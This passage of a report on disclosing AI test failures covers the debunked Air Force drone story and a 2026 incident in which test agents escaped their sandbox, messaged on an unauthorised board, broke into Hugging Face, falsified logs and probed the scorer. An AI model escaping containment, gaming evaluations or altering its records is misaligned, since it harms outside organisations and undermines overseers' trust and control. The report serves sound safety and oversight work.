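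The restriction leaked on Chinese social media. Meng, in *World's largest technical professional society bans Huawei staff*, reports that some leading Chinese scientists called it "anti-science". The China Computer Federation threatened to suspend its dealings with IEEE, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *IEEE Lifts Restriction on Huawei Employees*. IEEE asked the US government what the rules required and lifted the restriction on 2 June. Moura (2019), in *A message from the IEEE President*, told members that the society had acted quickly to protect its volunteers from penalties, and acknowledged that many of them had objected.

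In its replacement guidance, IEEE (2019) distinguished a listed company from its employees. Huawei's employees could again edit journals and review papers, and they could receive a mug at home.

IEEE restricted its members before asking the government, although it had reason to expect a helpful answer. In 2004 it had obtained a US Treasury ruling on papers from countries under sanctions. The Treasury allowed ordinary peer review and copy-editing but warned that substantial rewriting or co-authorship might break the law, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The Huawei restrictions came from a different department under different rules, so IEEE couldn't rely on the old ruling alone, but asking the government before the announcement might have prevented the dispute.

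NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, made a similar mistake in 2026. On 23 March its foundation published a handbook that tied submissions to US sanctions. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* explains that the conference had linked to a page covering more restrictions than it had to follow. The China Computer Federation urged researchers not to submit papers or help the conference, and another Chinese association said it would stop funding members to attend. On 27 March, Baptista of Reuters reported that NeurIPS had apologised, blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and returned to its narrower rule.

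Both organisations had gone further than the law required, which is understandable when doing too little can mean prison. They backed down within days because China supplies a large share of the papers and reviewers in these fields. A small society of AI testers would fear prosecution just as much, but its foreign members would have far less power to make it reconsider.

IEEE's reversal also did little for closed discussions. American export rules exempt information shared at conferences open to the interested public, but a private workshop doesn't qualify. Even under IEEE's revised guidance, Huawei's employees could join technical discussions on an email list only if the list was open or had a public archive. A tester at a closed meeting could therefore break the law by telling a guest from a listed company something the tester could lawfully have posted online. A society that holds closed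 meetings to encourage candour needs legal advice on whom to admit, even if its speakers don't plan to discuss anything classified.

### The drone that never attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton was the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations and commanded a group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where the air force tests advanced drones. On 23 and 24 May the Royal Aeronautical Society held a summit on future air and space combat at its London headquarters, with nearly 70 speakers and more than 200 delegates, including journalists. Hamilton spoke there about the benefits and dangers of autonomous weapons.

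He described a drone assigned to find surface-to-air missile sites and destroy them once a human operator gave final permission. The drone earned points for destroying sites, but the operator sometimes told it not to. "So what did it do? It killed the operator," he told the audience. When the trainers deducted points for killing the operator, the drone began destroying the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

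The story's logic is sound. If a machine earns points only for destroying targets, anyone who can refuse permission can keep it from earning them. A penalty for killing the operator discourages one way of avoiding refusals but leaves others, such as cutting the radio link that carries them. Researchers use the term "alignment problem" for the general difficulty of making an AI system do what its designers intend.

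The society published *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, a long article by two editors of its magazine, who described it as only a snapshot of the two days (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023). Hamilton's story appeared well down the page, under a heading about whether Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, was already here. The article introduced the story as "one simulated test" and quoted Hamilton as saying, "We were training it in simulation."

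By the start of June, the passage had spread around the world. Some posts included a screenshot of the article, and others retold the story in their own words. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed*, traced one Instagram video in which a YouTube commentator described the story as an air force simulation. When Defense News asked for an interview, the test wing replied that Hamilton was unavailable, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023).

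On 2 June the society added a correction saying that Hamilton had admitted to it that he "mis-spoke", and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, adding that the air force did not need to run it to see that such an outcome was plausible. An air force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, also denied that the service had run any such simulation. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn carried a version of the BBC's report, *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test*.

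### What an outsider can check

Hamilton's words are not in serious dispute, because he admitted to misspeaking and did not accuse the society of misquoting him. The air force's explanation was slightly different, as Stefanek thought his comments had been "taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal", which puts more of the blame on whoever repeated them. But the published passage gave plenty of context, and nothing in it suggested he was describing an imaginary test.

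The denials were broad. Hamilton said that the air force had not tested any weaponised AI "in this way (real or simulated)". His statement covers the drone in his story but leaves open whether other systems had misbehaved in other ways. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* questioned how much the air force's headquarters would know about an obscure simulation at Eglin. But Hamilton commanded a group there, so his own denial is harder to dismiss for that reason.

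Nobody has publicly identified the thought experiment's source. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) could not trace it, and acknowledged that it could not verify which simulations the air force or its partners had run.

The story was almost certainly hypothetical. It gave no date, software name or number of runs, and parts of it make little sense as an account of a real test. The War Zone asked how a drone that needed human permission to strike could have attacked the operator without it, and why its programmers would deduct points for hitting friendly forces instead of blocking such attacks. Experts were sceptical from the start. In DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled* (2023), Paul Scharre, who has written books on military AI, gave a more typical example of software exploiting its instructions.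 A program learning to play Tetris paused the game just before losing, so that it never lost.

Military secrecy makes even a true denial hard to prove. If a real simulation had gone as the story described, the record would have been on a government computer and quite possibly classified, and the air force could have issued much the same statement. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, told DefenseScoop that the story confirmed the worst fears of people who already distrusted the military's use of AI. He thought the retraction made no difference to them once the story was out. By contrast, the UK's AI Security Institute could report ten bad runs out of 122 in 2026 and describe what the agents had done.

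### What would have prevented the mistake

The easiest precaution would have been to send Hamilton the paragraph before publishing it. A claim that a military AI killed its operator, even in simulation, is startling enough to check with the speaker. CROSS, the British scheme for structural engineers, does this kind of check on every report. Robinson and Bridgewater were covering dozens of talks and might not have had time to check each one, but they needed to check only the most startling claim. Hamilton would presumably have corrected the words "simulated test". He might also have passed the paragraph to the air force's press office, which could have delayed it or asked the society to drop it. If the society had dropped it, readers would have missed a useful warning.

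The Chatham House Rule, which many British meetings use, would have worked less well. It lets listeners repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it or whom the speaker works for. Under the rule, the society could have reported only that an unnamed speaker had described a drone killing its operator. Readers would not have known whom to ask about it, so the story might have been even harder to correct. The flight testers' agreement would have prevented publication without Hamilton's written consent, but it was designed for engineers talking among themselves, and the London summit had invited journalists.

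The word "hypothetical" would have helped most if Hamilton had used it himself. The editors couldn't have added it, because they believed he was describing a test. A society could ask its speakers to label each example with a term such as "operational event", "live test", "simulation" or "thought experiment". This would take a few seconds and would also help the audience in the room, who may have been misled too.

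The position of the label also matters. The society put its correction on its own website, but a copy of the article saved on the reading service Readwise doesn't include it. A screenshot can also leave out a warning at the top of a page. If the sentence itself had begun "In one thought experiment", those words would have stayed with the passage unless someone deliberately removed them.

Even if officials had examined Hamilton's slides in a prepublication review, they might not have caught the problem, because he may have only told the story aloud.

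The air force could have done more after the correction. Shanahan thought Hamilton had received a lot of unfair criticism, and wanted the air force to let him meet 20 defence reporters and explain how the military tests AI. When DefenseScoop asked for an interview, the air force replied only that it would look for opportunities to share information. Other military testers could reasonably conclude that giving an interesting talk about AI failures was not worth the trouble. That is a pity, because Hamilton was right about the danger. By 2026, labs were reporting real tests in which AI agents broke rules to finish a task.

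### Lawful routes for classified concerns

An engineer who knows about a dangerous classified failure can lawfully report it, but only to people authorized to receive the report. American military personnel may go to a member of Congress or an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct within a department, and the law forbids reprisals against them. Another law protects employees of defence contractors who report gross mismanagement of a contract or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. They can go to an inspector general, Congress, or a manager at their company who is responsible for investigating misconduct. In every case, classified details must be sent securely to someone with the right clearance.

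Intelligence agencies have a separate procedure, which Congress created in 1998. An employee or contractor takes an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees. An employee whose complaint doesn't reach the committees may approach them directly, after telling the inspector general and getting instructions for doing so securely. The law covers serious problems and abuses but not differences of opinion about policy. An agency could try to dismiss a warning about an unreliable AI system as a technical disagreement.

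Engineers who think officials classified a failure to avoid embarrassment have a gentler option, which is to challenge the classification. The executive order encourages people with authorised access to do so if they believe a classification is wrong, forbids retaliation against them and lets them appeal to a panel outside their own agency. A successful challenge could allow the whole account to be published, so this route is the most likely to help other engineers. But it requires patience and won't work if the information really is dangerous.

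These routes depend on independent officials. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials. Engineers deciding whether to trust an inspector general probably know about the dismissals.

Even a diligent inspector general can't replace an engineering society, because an investigation may force one programme to fix its fault while testers on other programmes never hear about it. A society can't pass on the lesson by listening to the engineer itself, because its officers would need a clearance and a need to know. Hiring a lawyer to hear members' accounts could work for trade secrets, but here the government would have to authorise that lawyer to receive the information. A society can still safely publish a guide to the lawful routes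 for disclosure and keep a list of lawyers experienced in using them.

### What governments publish about their AI tests

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983 because it didn't trust the armed services to evaluate their own purchases. The director sends Congress an annual report and publishes an unclassified version, which often describes serious faults in expensive weapons. But the report for 2021 came in two editions, and the public one left out some findings on weaknesses.

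On AI, the office has mostly published test methods, and as of 2026 outsiders seldom learn how a particular system failed. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued a manual that gives testers across the services a common approach to the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the office from 94 staff to 46, arguing that much of its work was redundant. The remaining staff oversee a growing number of AI programmes.

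Governments also test frontier labs' civilian models and withhold some of the results. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has tested whether Anthropic's models could help someone build one. Only people with access to nuclear secrets can judge whether a model's answer is dangerously accurate. According to Anthropic's 2025 safety report on its Claude Opus 4 model, the agency shares only high-level results and guidance with the company, which does not publish them. Anthropic may therefore not know exactly what its model got right.

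In August 2025 Anthropic and the agency announced a filter, based on some of that work, that distinguishes dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic planned to share the approach with other companies, which could use such a filter without seeing the answers that had worried the government's experts. This is a good way to handle failures that are too dangerous to describe, although users must trust the designers' judgement of what counts as dangerous.

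Some results are withheld for reasons other than military secrecy or export controls. In October 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, helped run an exercise in which researchers found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. Wired reported in August 2025 that the agency had finished a report on the exercise but never published it, and quoted people involved who blamed the change of administration. Testers would also have learned from the report where the government's own guidance on AI risk was hard to apply. No secrecy law prevented its release, so a society that had taken part could have published its own account.

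Some proposals would have labs report serious problems to the government without telling the public. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, argues that developers should write a detailed case that a model does not threaten national security before releasing it. They would then have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering anything that weakened the case. The agency could investigate and order every relevant developer to improve its safeguards.

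Ortega's definition would cover many near misses, since a discovery can weaken the case before anyone is hurt. But the proposal applies only to models that are already public, so it would not cover failures in tests of unreleased ones. It would spread fixes between labs faster than a voluntary society could, because developers would have to obey the agency's orders. However, if the agency kept the details secret, engineers at other labs might have to change a safeguard without learning what had gone wrong, and could easily miss the same fault in a different form.

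## How AI test failures are disclosed today

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, announced that a system of autonomous AI agents had broken into its servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described what the agents had reached, including some internal datasets and credentials. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not yet know which model was behind it. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own, and that they had been taking a test.

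The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI was running it on several models with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The agents got past both restrictions, then attacked Hugging Face to look for something that would help them cheat.

### Who told the public, and when

Outsiders learned in stages, over about six weeks, what had happened. The sequence below comes from Hugging Face, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had invited in.

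| What happened | When | When the public learned | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet | Late May | August | OpenAI |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI connected the attack to its own test | 20 July | 21 July | OpenAI |
| Agents took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | 13–19 July | August | OpenAI |
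| About 1,200 agents communicated with one another, and about 700 joined the attack | 8–13 July | 26 August | METR |

OpenAI disclosed its part quickly, a day after discovering it, but its own staff had seen warning signs about six weeks before the break-in. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and on 5 July the company opened a security incident. The security team rebuilt the affected service, but the leaders of that response were not aware of the message board or its significance. OpenAI then resumed the tests, and by 8 July the agents were communicating again. A public disclosure law would not have fixed this, because the people it would have required to report the danger didn't know about it.

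Both companies revised their accounts as they learned more. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July and later corrected what it had said about the attack's length, the datasets and third parties. Early reports of any accident contain errors, but here readers could see the corrections.

OpenAI's early statements were harder to interpret. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", but a week later it described the second model as a research prototype it had never intended to release. It also credited its security team with discovering the activity internally, but didn't say when. The August timeline dates the security alert to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

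In between, Reuters reported that OpenAI had taken several days to connect its agents to the break-in. According to Smith's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" in the report but did not identify them. OpenAI's own timeline later confirmed that a week passed between the last serious attack on Hugging Face and the discovery of who was responsible.

Fortune (2026) described significant pressure on OpenAI from security researchers and executives to publish more. Much of that pressure arose because the victim had noticed the attack and gone public first. The organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing, so Anthropic could largely choose when to disclose the break-ins.

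### What METR added

OpenAI first explained the attack as an attempt to find the test's solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The agents already had a way to produce answers that would have passed, but they wrongly expected the scorer to also check whether they had obtained those answers honestly. OpenAI's August account likewise describes agents working for days to get past a check that did not exist.

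Many of the agents were given tasks they could not solve by the intended method. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that those tasks made up 93 percent of the ones discussed on the agents' message board. Other testers can use this finding immediately by removing impossible tasks or giving agents an approved way to report one and stop.

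METR also found that at least 7 percent of the transcripts it examined contained records the agents had deliberately falsified. Every case it found was a small experiment. But testers depend on these logs much as accident investigators depend on flight recorders, and an agent, unlike an aircraft, can try to alter the record of its own behavior.

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts. When they pointed out that these were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much fuller set. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

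OpenAI also set limits on the investigation. It chose the dates to be covered, which excluded most of the earlier trouble during training and the later attack on its own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, and Redwood Research notes that everything else was out of scope. METR therefore could not judge whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or whether the planned repairs would work. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it allowed only thirty verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report had more than a hundred.

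METR states that, apart from redactions it points out in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admits, as few investigators would, that it worried a report might discourage other labs from inviting investigators, and that this worry affected some drafting and redaction decisions. Critics of the arrangement wanted an investigator with access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which does not need an airline's invitation. METR's findings are still far more informative than anything OpenAI had published in July, and OpenAI did not have to let anyone in.

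### The channels compared

Few test failures get this much scrutiny. Most that become public do so through a handful of routes. Labs also exchange information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, a trade association. A coalition of technology companies has proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE).

| Channel | Who reports | To whom | What becomes public | What is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
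| System card | The lab | Everyone | Selected test results when a model is released | Models the lab never releases |
| Outside evaluation | Government institutes, private firms and nonprofits | The lab, and often the public | Scores, methods and some failures | Whatever the terms of access exclude |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | The database's editors | A summary with links to sources | Failures that nobody has published |
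| Compulsory report | The developer | A government office | Usually only combined figures | Most near misses |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | One another | General statements about progress | Individual cases |
| SAFE (proposed) | Participating organisations | The exchange | Preliminary reports and recommendations | Failures at labs that do not take part |

### System cards

A system card is the report a lab publishes when it releases a model, covering the tests it ran and the risks it found. System cards contain some of the most candid material that labs publish. OpenAI's 2024 card for its o1 model described a hacking exercise whose target had failed to start because of a fault in the test setup. The model found an unintended way round the problem and obtained the answer. A similar failure occurred in July 2026, when agents with broken tasks again looked for a way outside the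 test. OpenAI had published the earlier example itself, so disclosure alone didn't ensure that anyone would act on it.

The lab chooses what goes into a model card and, until recently, could choose whether to publish one. In spring 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before publishing its model card. Since January 2026 California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks.

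Neither custom nor the Californian rule would have led OpenAI to publish a system card for the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release that model. GPT-5.6 Sol was available to customers, but Redwood Research attributes only about 5 percent of the agents' activity to it, so even a fully honest system card for Sol would have left out most of the incident. This gap in disclosure grows as labs do more of their work with models they don't release.

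### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators usually publish measurements of what a model can do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, for instance, reports that OpenAI's model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges in one set of cybersecurity tests, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such figures help outsiders judge how fast the danger is growing. Another tester would also want to know how many runs the evaluators had to discard and why.

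AISI, the British government's institute, went further in its report on agents that acted against real people. It named the models involved and attributed 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5. It acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider its policy of allowing internet access as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time. Before publishing, it notified GitHub, the software platform where much of the activity took place, and worked with the company to remove what the agents had left behind. It also planned to ask METR for an independent review.

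According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's 35-page technical report lists five possible contributing factors. Some commentators still wondered whether such incidents were stunts to advertise the models' power. That is a poor explanation for a public body's account of its own mistakes, but it shows how little some readers trust voluntary disclosures.

In December 2026 AISI reported that two newer OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network. It also disclosed that a setup error had given the models more initial access than intended. Without this disclosure, readers would have thought the result was a slightly more accurate measure of the models' skill than it was. A private firm that relies on labs for contracts has less freedom to be this frank.

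Governments also exchange findings on test methods. In one joint exercise, institutes from several countries tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity risks. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks, and Britain led on cybersecurity. The institutes concentrated on problems with the tests rather than on ranking the models, which is close to what engineers do at a good technical meeting. But only institutions took part, and the exercise covered only tests they had planned together.

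Failures also appear in research papers, where they can be easy to miss. In a comment on CircleID's article about SAFE, a reader recalled that researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, had mentioned an agent's escape from its training environment as an anecdote in a much longer paper. The press did not report it for months.

### The AI Incident Database

Anyone can send a report to the AI Incident Database, Sean McGregor's catalogue, which opened to the public in 2020. Editors check each submission and group reports about the same event into one entry. They accept near misses as well as harm, so the database could in principle include test failures that most legal definitions of an incident exclude.

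In practice, the database's sources are mostly news stories and other published documents. Typical entries concern a chatbot that allegedly encouraged a teenager's suicide, or face-swapping software that criminals allegedly used for fraud. A lab's failed test usually can't be added until the lab, a victim or a journalist has published something about it. A tester who submitted an unpublished account would be disclosing an employer's secrets, with no more protection than if they had posted it on a blog.

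The database is still useful for checking whether a failure resembles earlier ones, and it keeps a public record that no company controls. But a news story rarely includes the prompts, settings or logs that an engineer needs to reproduce a fault.

### Compulsory reports to governments

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law covers four kinds of event:

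- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, that results in death or injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.
- A model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to elicit deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The break-in at Hugging Face fits this list badly. Nobody was injured, and the financial damage was limited. The agents did falsify some records to fool a scorer, but lawyers could dispute whether that counted as deceiving the developer and how much it increased the risk of catastrophe. LawAI concludes that it is unclear whether existing state laws cover the incident, and that they will certainly miss others like it. It objects to making basic reporting depend on several contested conditions at once. The objection is sound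 because an engineer who has just found an escaped agent can say what it accessed, but may need months to establish what it was trying to do.

New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours once its duties begin in January 2027. In the EU, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code that helps companies comply gives them two days to file a first report on severe disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and up to fifteen for other harms. The EU's rules cover models that companies place on the European market, so a prototype used only inside a Californian lab may fall outside them.

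The main advantage of compulsory reports is that a company can't withhold one to avoid embarrassment. But other testers may learn almost nothing from them. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised yearly summary. The summary could show how often labs report a loss of control, but probably not which precaution failed.

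California's law also requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from anyone, so a tester could file one without the employer's permission. The tester's protection from dismissal would depend on their job and the danger they report. The office has no duty to share the lesson with other labs.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is where labs tell each other about dangers without telling the public. Its members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all of them signed a voluntary agreement to share information in three categories, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out:

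- Vulnerabilities, such as a type of prompt that gets past a model's safeguards.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them.
- Capabilities of concern, such as skill at cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, or acting autonomously.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use shared information only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses: detecting threats, developing models safely, preparing for incidents, evaluating models, building safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal guidance, monitoring, and finding weaknesses in the member's own systems. Like the flight testers' disclosure agreement, these limits let a company reveal a weakness with less fear that a rival will exploit it commercially. The Forum also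 built legal safeguards to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law, so it has dealt with two objections company lawyers raise.

The categories suit flaws in models better than flaws in tests. An agent that breaks out of its environment probably shows a capability of concern. A misleading prompt, an unsolvable task or an internet connection left on by mistake does not clearly fit any of them, although such faults contributed to the failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. Members could reasonably decide to share these faults too, because "model evaluations" is a permitted use of shared information.

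The Frontier Model Forum's claims of success are vague. Its *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets on questions that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. By May 2026 it reported "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it did not give an example of an improvement, count the items shared, or indicate whether all six members contribute. CROSS, the structural engineers' scheme, also struggles to prove that it prevents accidents, but anyone can read its reports and judge their quality.

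Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a public list of working attacks would help attackers. The Forum could still publish how many warnings members exchanged and how many led to a change, without describing any of them. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a legislative hearing in June that he had joined because information about AI risks needed to get from industry to the public and policymakers. Meserole (2026) distinguishes the Forum's public website from the private channel, which carries the specific warnings.

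Nobody outside the Forum knows whether it circulated a warning about the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic says its review of past tests began with OpenAI's public announcement, which suggests that no earlier private warning had prompted a review. OpenAI had hardly any time to send a private warning, because it learned it was responsible only the day before the announcement. It could have warned other members about its agents' unauthorised messages in late May, but that observation did not even reach the people leading OpenAI's own response in July.

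The Forum wants compulsory reporting to have narrow definitions, written with the help of the companies that would have to report, and deadlines that leave time for analysis. It thinks near misses usually belong in voluntary channels, and that sharing a lesson voluntarily should not trigger a legal duty to report it. The companies have an obvious interest in all of these proposals, but the last is still a good one, because a lab that expects a warning to a rival to start a government inquiry will send fewer warnings. But if near misses go only into a private channel, neither regulators nor the public can tell whether the labs are having more of them.

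### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, a coalition, the Open Secure AI Alliance, proposed a system that would cover such incidents directly. The draft came from contributors at Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and other members, including Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's aviation reporting system as an example of the learning the alliance hopes to bring to AI.

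Members would have to report when an AI system accessed or exploited someone else's system without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected the probing was unauthorised. They would also have to report some near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes a rule that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a member would have to report an incident even if the agent believed it was in a simulation. This standard is much clearer than California's definition, because a tester can usually see from the logs whether an agent entered someone else's server. Anthropic's three incidents and OpenAI's attack would all have qualified.

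The draft sets a series of deadlines:

- Tell the affected organisation as soon as possible.
- Tell exposed customers within 72 hours, a limit that Cybersecurity Dive reports.
- Send SAFE a first confidential report within four business days.
- Publish preliminary facts within 30 days, where appropriate.
- Report on repairs within 90 days.

OpenAI's first statement would have easily met the 30-day deadline if the deadline had run from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. SAFE would have made more difference if its deadline had run from an earlier date. A rule on near misses might have covered the unauthorised internet access that OpenAI's staff noticed in late May, provided those staff knew about the rule and could invoke it.

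According to TinyFish, a company that makes AI agents, members would have to keep nine kinds of evidence after an incident, including prompts, records of what the agent did, its permissions, and human approvals. Nvidia's Justin Boitano compared the software surrounding an agent, which monitors everything the agent does, to a flight recorder. TinyFish objects that a list of required evidence also determines which incidents anyone can later reconstruct. For the July attack, the agents' logs would have shown almost everything except why one team's observation in May never reached another team in July. The draft calls for reviews of human operations as well as software, so investigators could ask about this, but they would rely on people's memories and messages rather than the preserved logs.

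SAFE would publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings, and look for faults that recur across companies. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, wants governance that no single vendor or part of the industry controls. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers".

The proposal had not visibly become a working system by early December 2026. SAFE's rules were open for comment in August, and there is no public sign that it has received a report. The alliance began under Nvidia's leadership in late July and has since moved to the Linux Foundation. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reported the move at the start of September in *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, and Linux Foundation (2026) formally announced it on 14 September.

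OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not in the Open Secure AI Alliance when it launched, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*, and they do not appear to have joined since. Microsoft and SpaceX were among the founders. The three absent companies may distrust the alliance's motives because it campaigns for open models, which compete with the models they sell. But a system for learning from escaped agents would be much less useful without the companies that have reported the most serious escapes.

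SAFE also cannot offer immunity. Its draft leaves regulators and injured parties with all their legal rights, and TinyFish points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could therefore demand the evidence a company had preserved for SAFE. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. Cybersecurity firms do regularly exchange threat information, but it usually concerns an outside attacker, which makes it easier to share than proof of a firm's own negligence.

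Gabriel Accascina, the pilot who faulted SAFE for lacking a public intermediary like NASA, also wants individual reports to stay confidential and lessons to be public by default. Exceptions would be narrow, and someone other than the company involved could review them. The draft allows publication but permits much more withholding than he would.

A reader who commented on Accascina's article at CircleID doubted that lawmakers would ever grant AI companies the limited immunity that pilots get. He added that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft go astray without anybody reporting it, whereas outsiders can't see into a lab. A lab that reports an escape nobody noticed may therefore be creating the only evidence against itself, while a pilot who reports an error is often admitting something the authorities could discover anyway. Accascina agreed that the reader had made a very good point,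 and replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists.

### What ACM, IEEE and AAAI do

Existing societies mostly deal with AI failures through publications, standards and codes of ethics. Since 1985, an ACM committee has sponsored the RISKS Forum, a moderated online digest where people describe and discuss computer system failures, usually under their own names. It may be the closest thing computing has to the old engineering meetings, but it offers contributors no confidentiality, and much of its material comes from reports that are already public.

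IEEE published a standard for the fail-safe design of autonomous systems in 2024. Designers can learn from such a standard what to do when a machine fails, but it is not a means of collecting accounts of actual failures.

AAAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, is a scientific society for AI researchers. Its proceedings carried the 2021 paper that introduced the AI Incident Database. With ACM, it also runs a conference on AI, ethics and society, where researchers have proposed better reporting systems. One of those papers, *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, argues for the kind of adverse event reporting long used in healthcare and transport, because many dangers appear only after a company has released a model. This is research about reporting, not a channel for submitting reports. None of the three societies appears to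 run a confidential reporting scheme for failed AI tests, or to hold closed workshops on them as the flight testers do.

### Where the individual tester fits

Most of these channels are meant for reports from companies or institutes, but several accept individuals. SAFE's draft invites independent researchers. The AI Incident Database and California's Office of Emergency Services accept reports from anyone, and SB 53 requires each large lab to have an internal anonymous channel. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit, runs Third Opinion, a service that lets lab employees anonymously ask independent experts questions without sharing confidential material.

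Third Opinion comes closest to serving testers as people with professional questions. It can help an employee decide whether a worry is justified, which is valuable when their colleagues all disagree, but it does not publish regular lessons for other testers. Testers use the remaining routes as whistleblowers, members of the public or authors who need their employer's approval. None of these routes lets a tester describe a failure in confidence to others who do the same work, answer their questions, and then have the lesson shared anonymously. The claim that no channel is built around the tester as a professional holds in this narrower sense.

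The OpenAI team that noticed the agents' behaviour in late May had few good options. They could press their managers, or use the company's hotline if they thought the matter serious enough. A report to California might have seemed excessive, since nobody had been hurt and the agents had not yet attacked Hugging Face. The AI Incident Database would have needed a public source. OpenAI could have warned its rivals through the Frontier Model Forum, but that was the company's decision. A research paper would have needed approval and probably months of work. Anthropic's models had already broken into one outside organisation during a test in April without Anthropic realising it. A short anonymous note from OpenAI's team in June might have led someone at Anthropic to check the logs.

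## What a professional body for AI testers would need

The OpenAI team that noticed its agents misbehaving in May 2026 could have written a short confidential note, but someone would have had to receive it, check it and pass on the lesson. A professional body could do this. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposed in 2024 that people should be able to report AI incidents to an independent outside organisation, such as a professional association. CSET wanted these voluntary reports to supplement compulsory reports from companies and reports from the public, because it thought no one kind was adequate by itself.

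### Seven design choices

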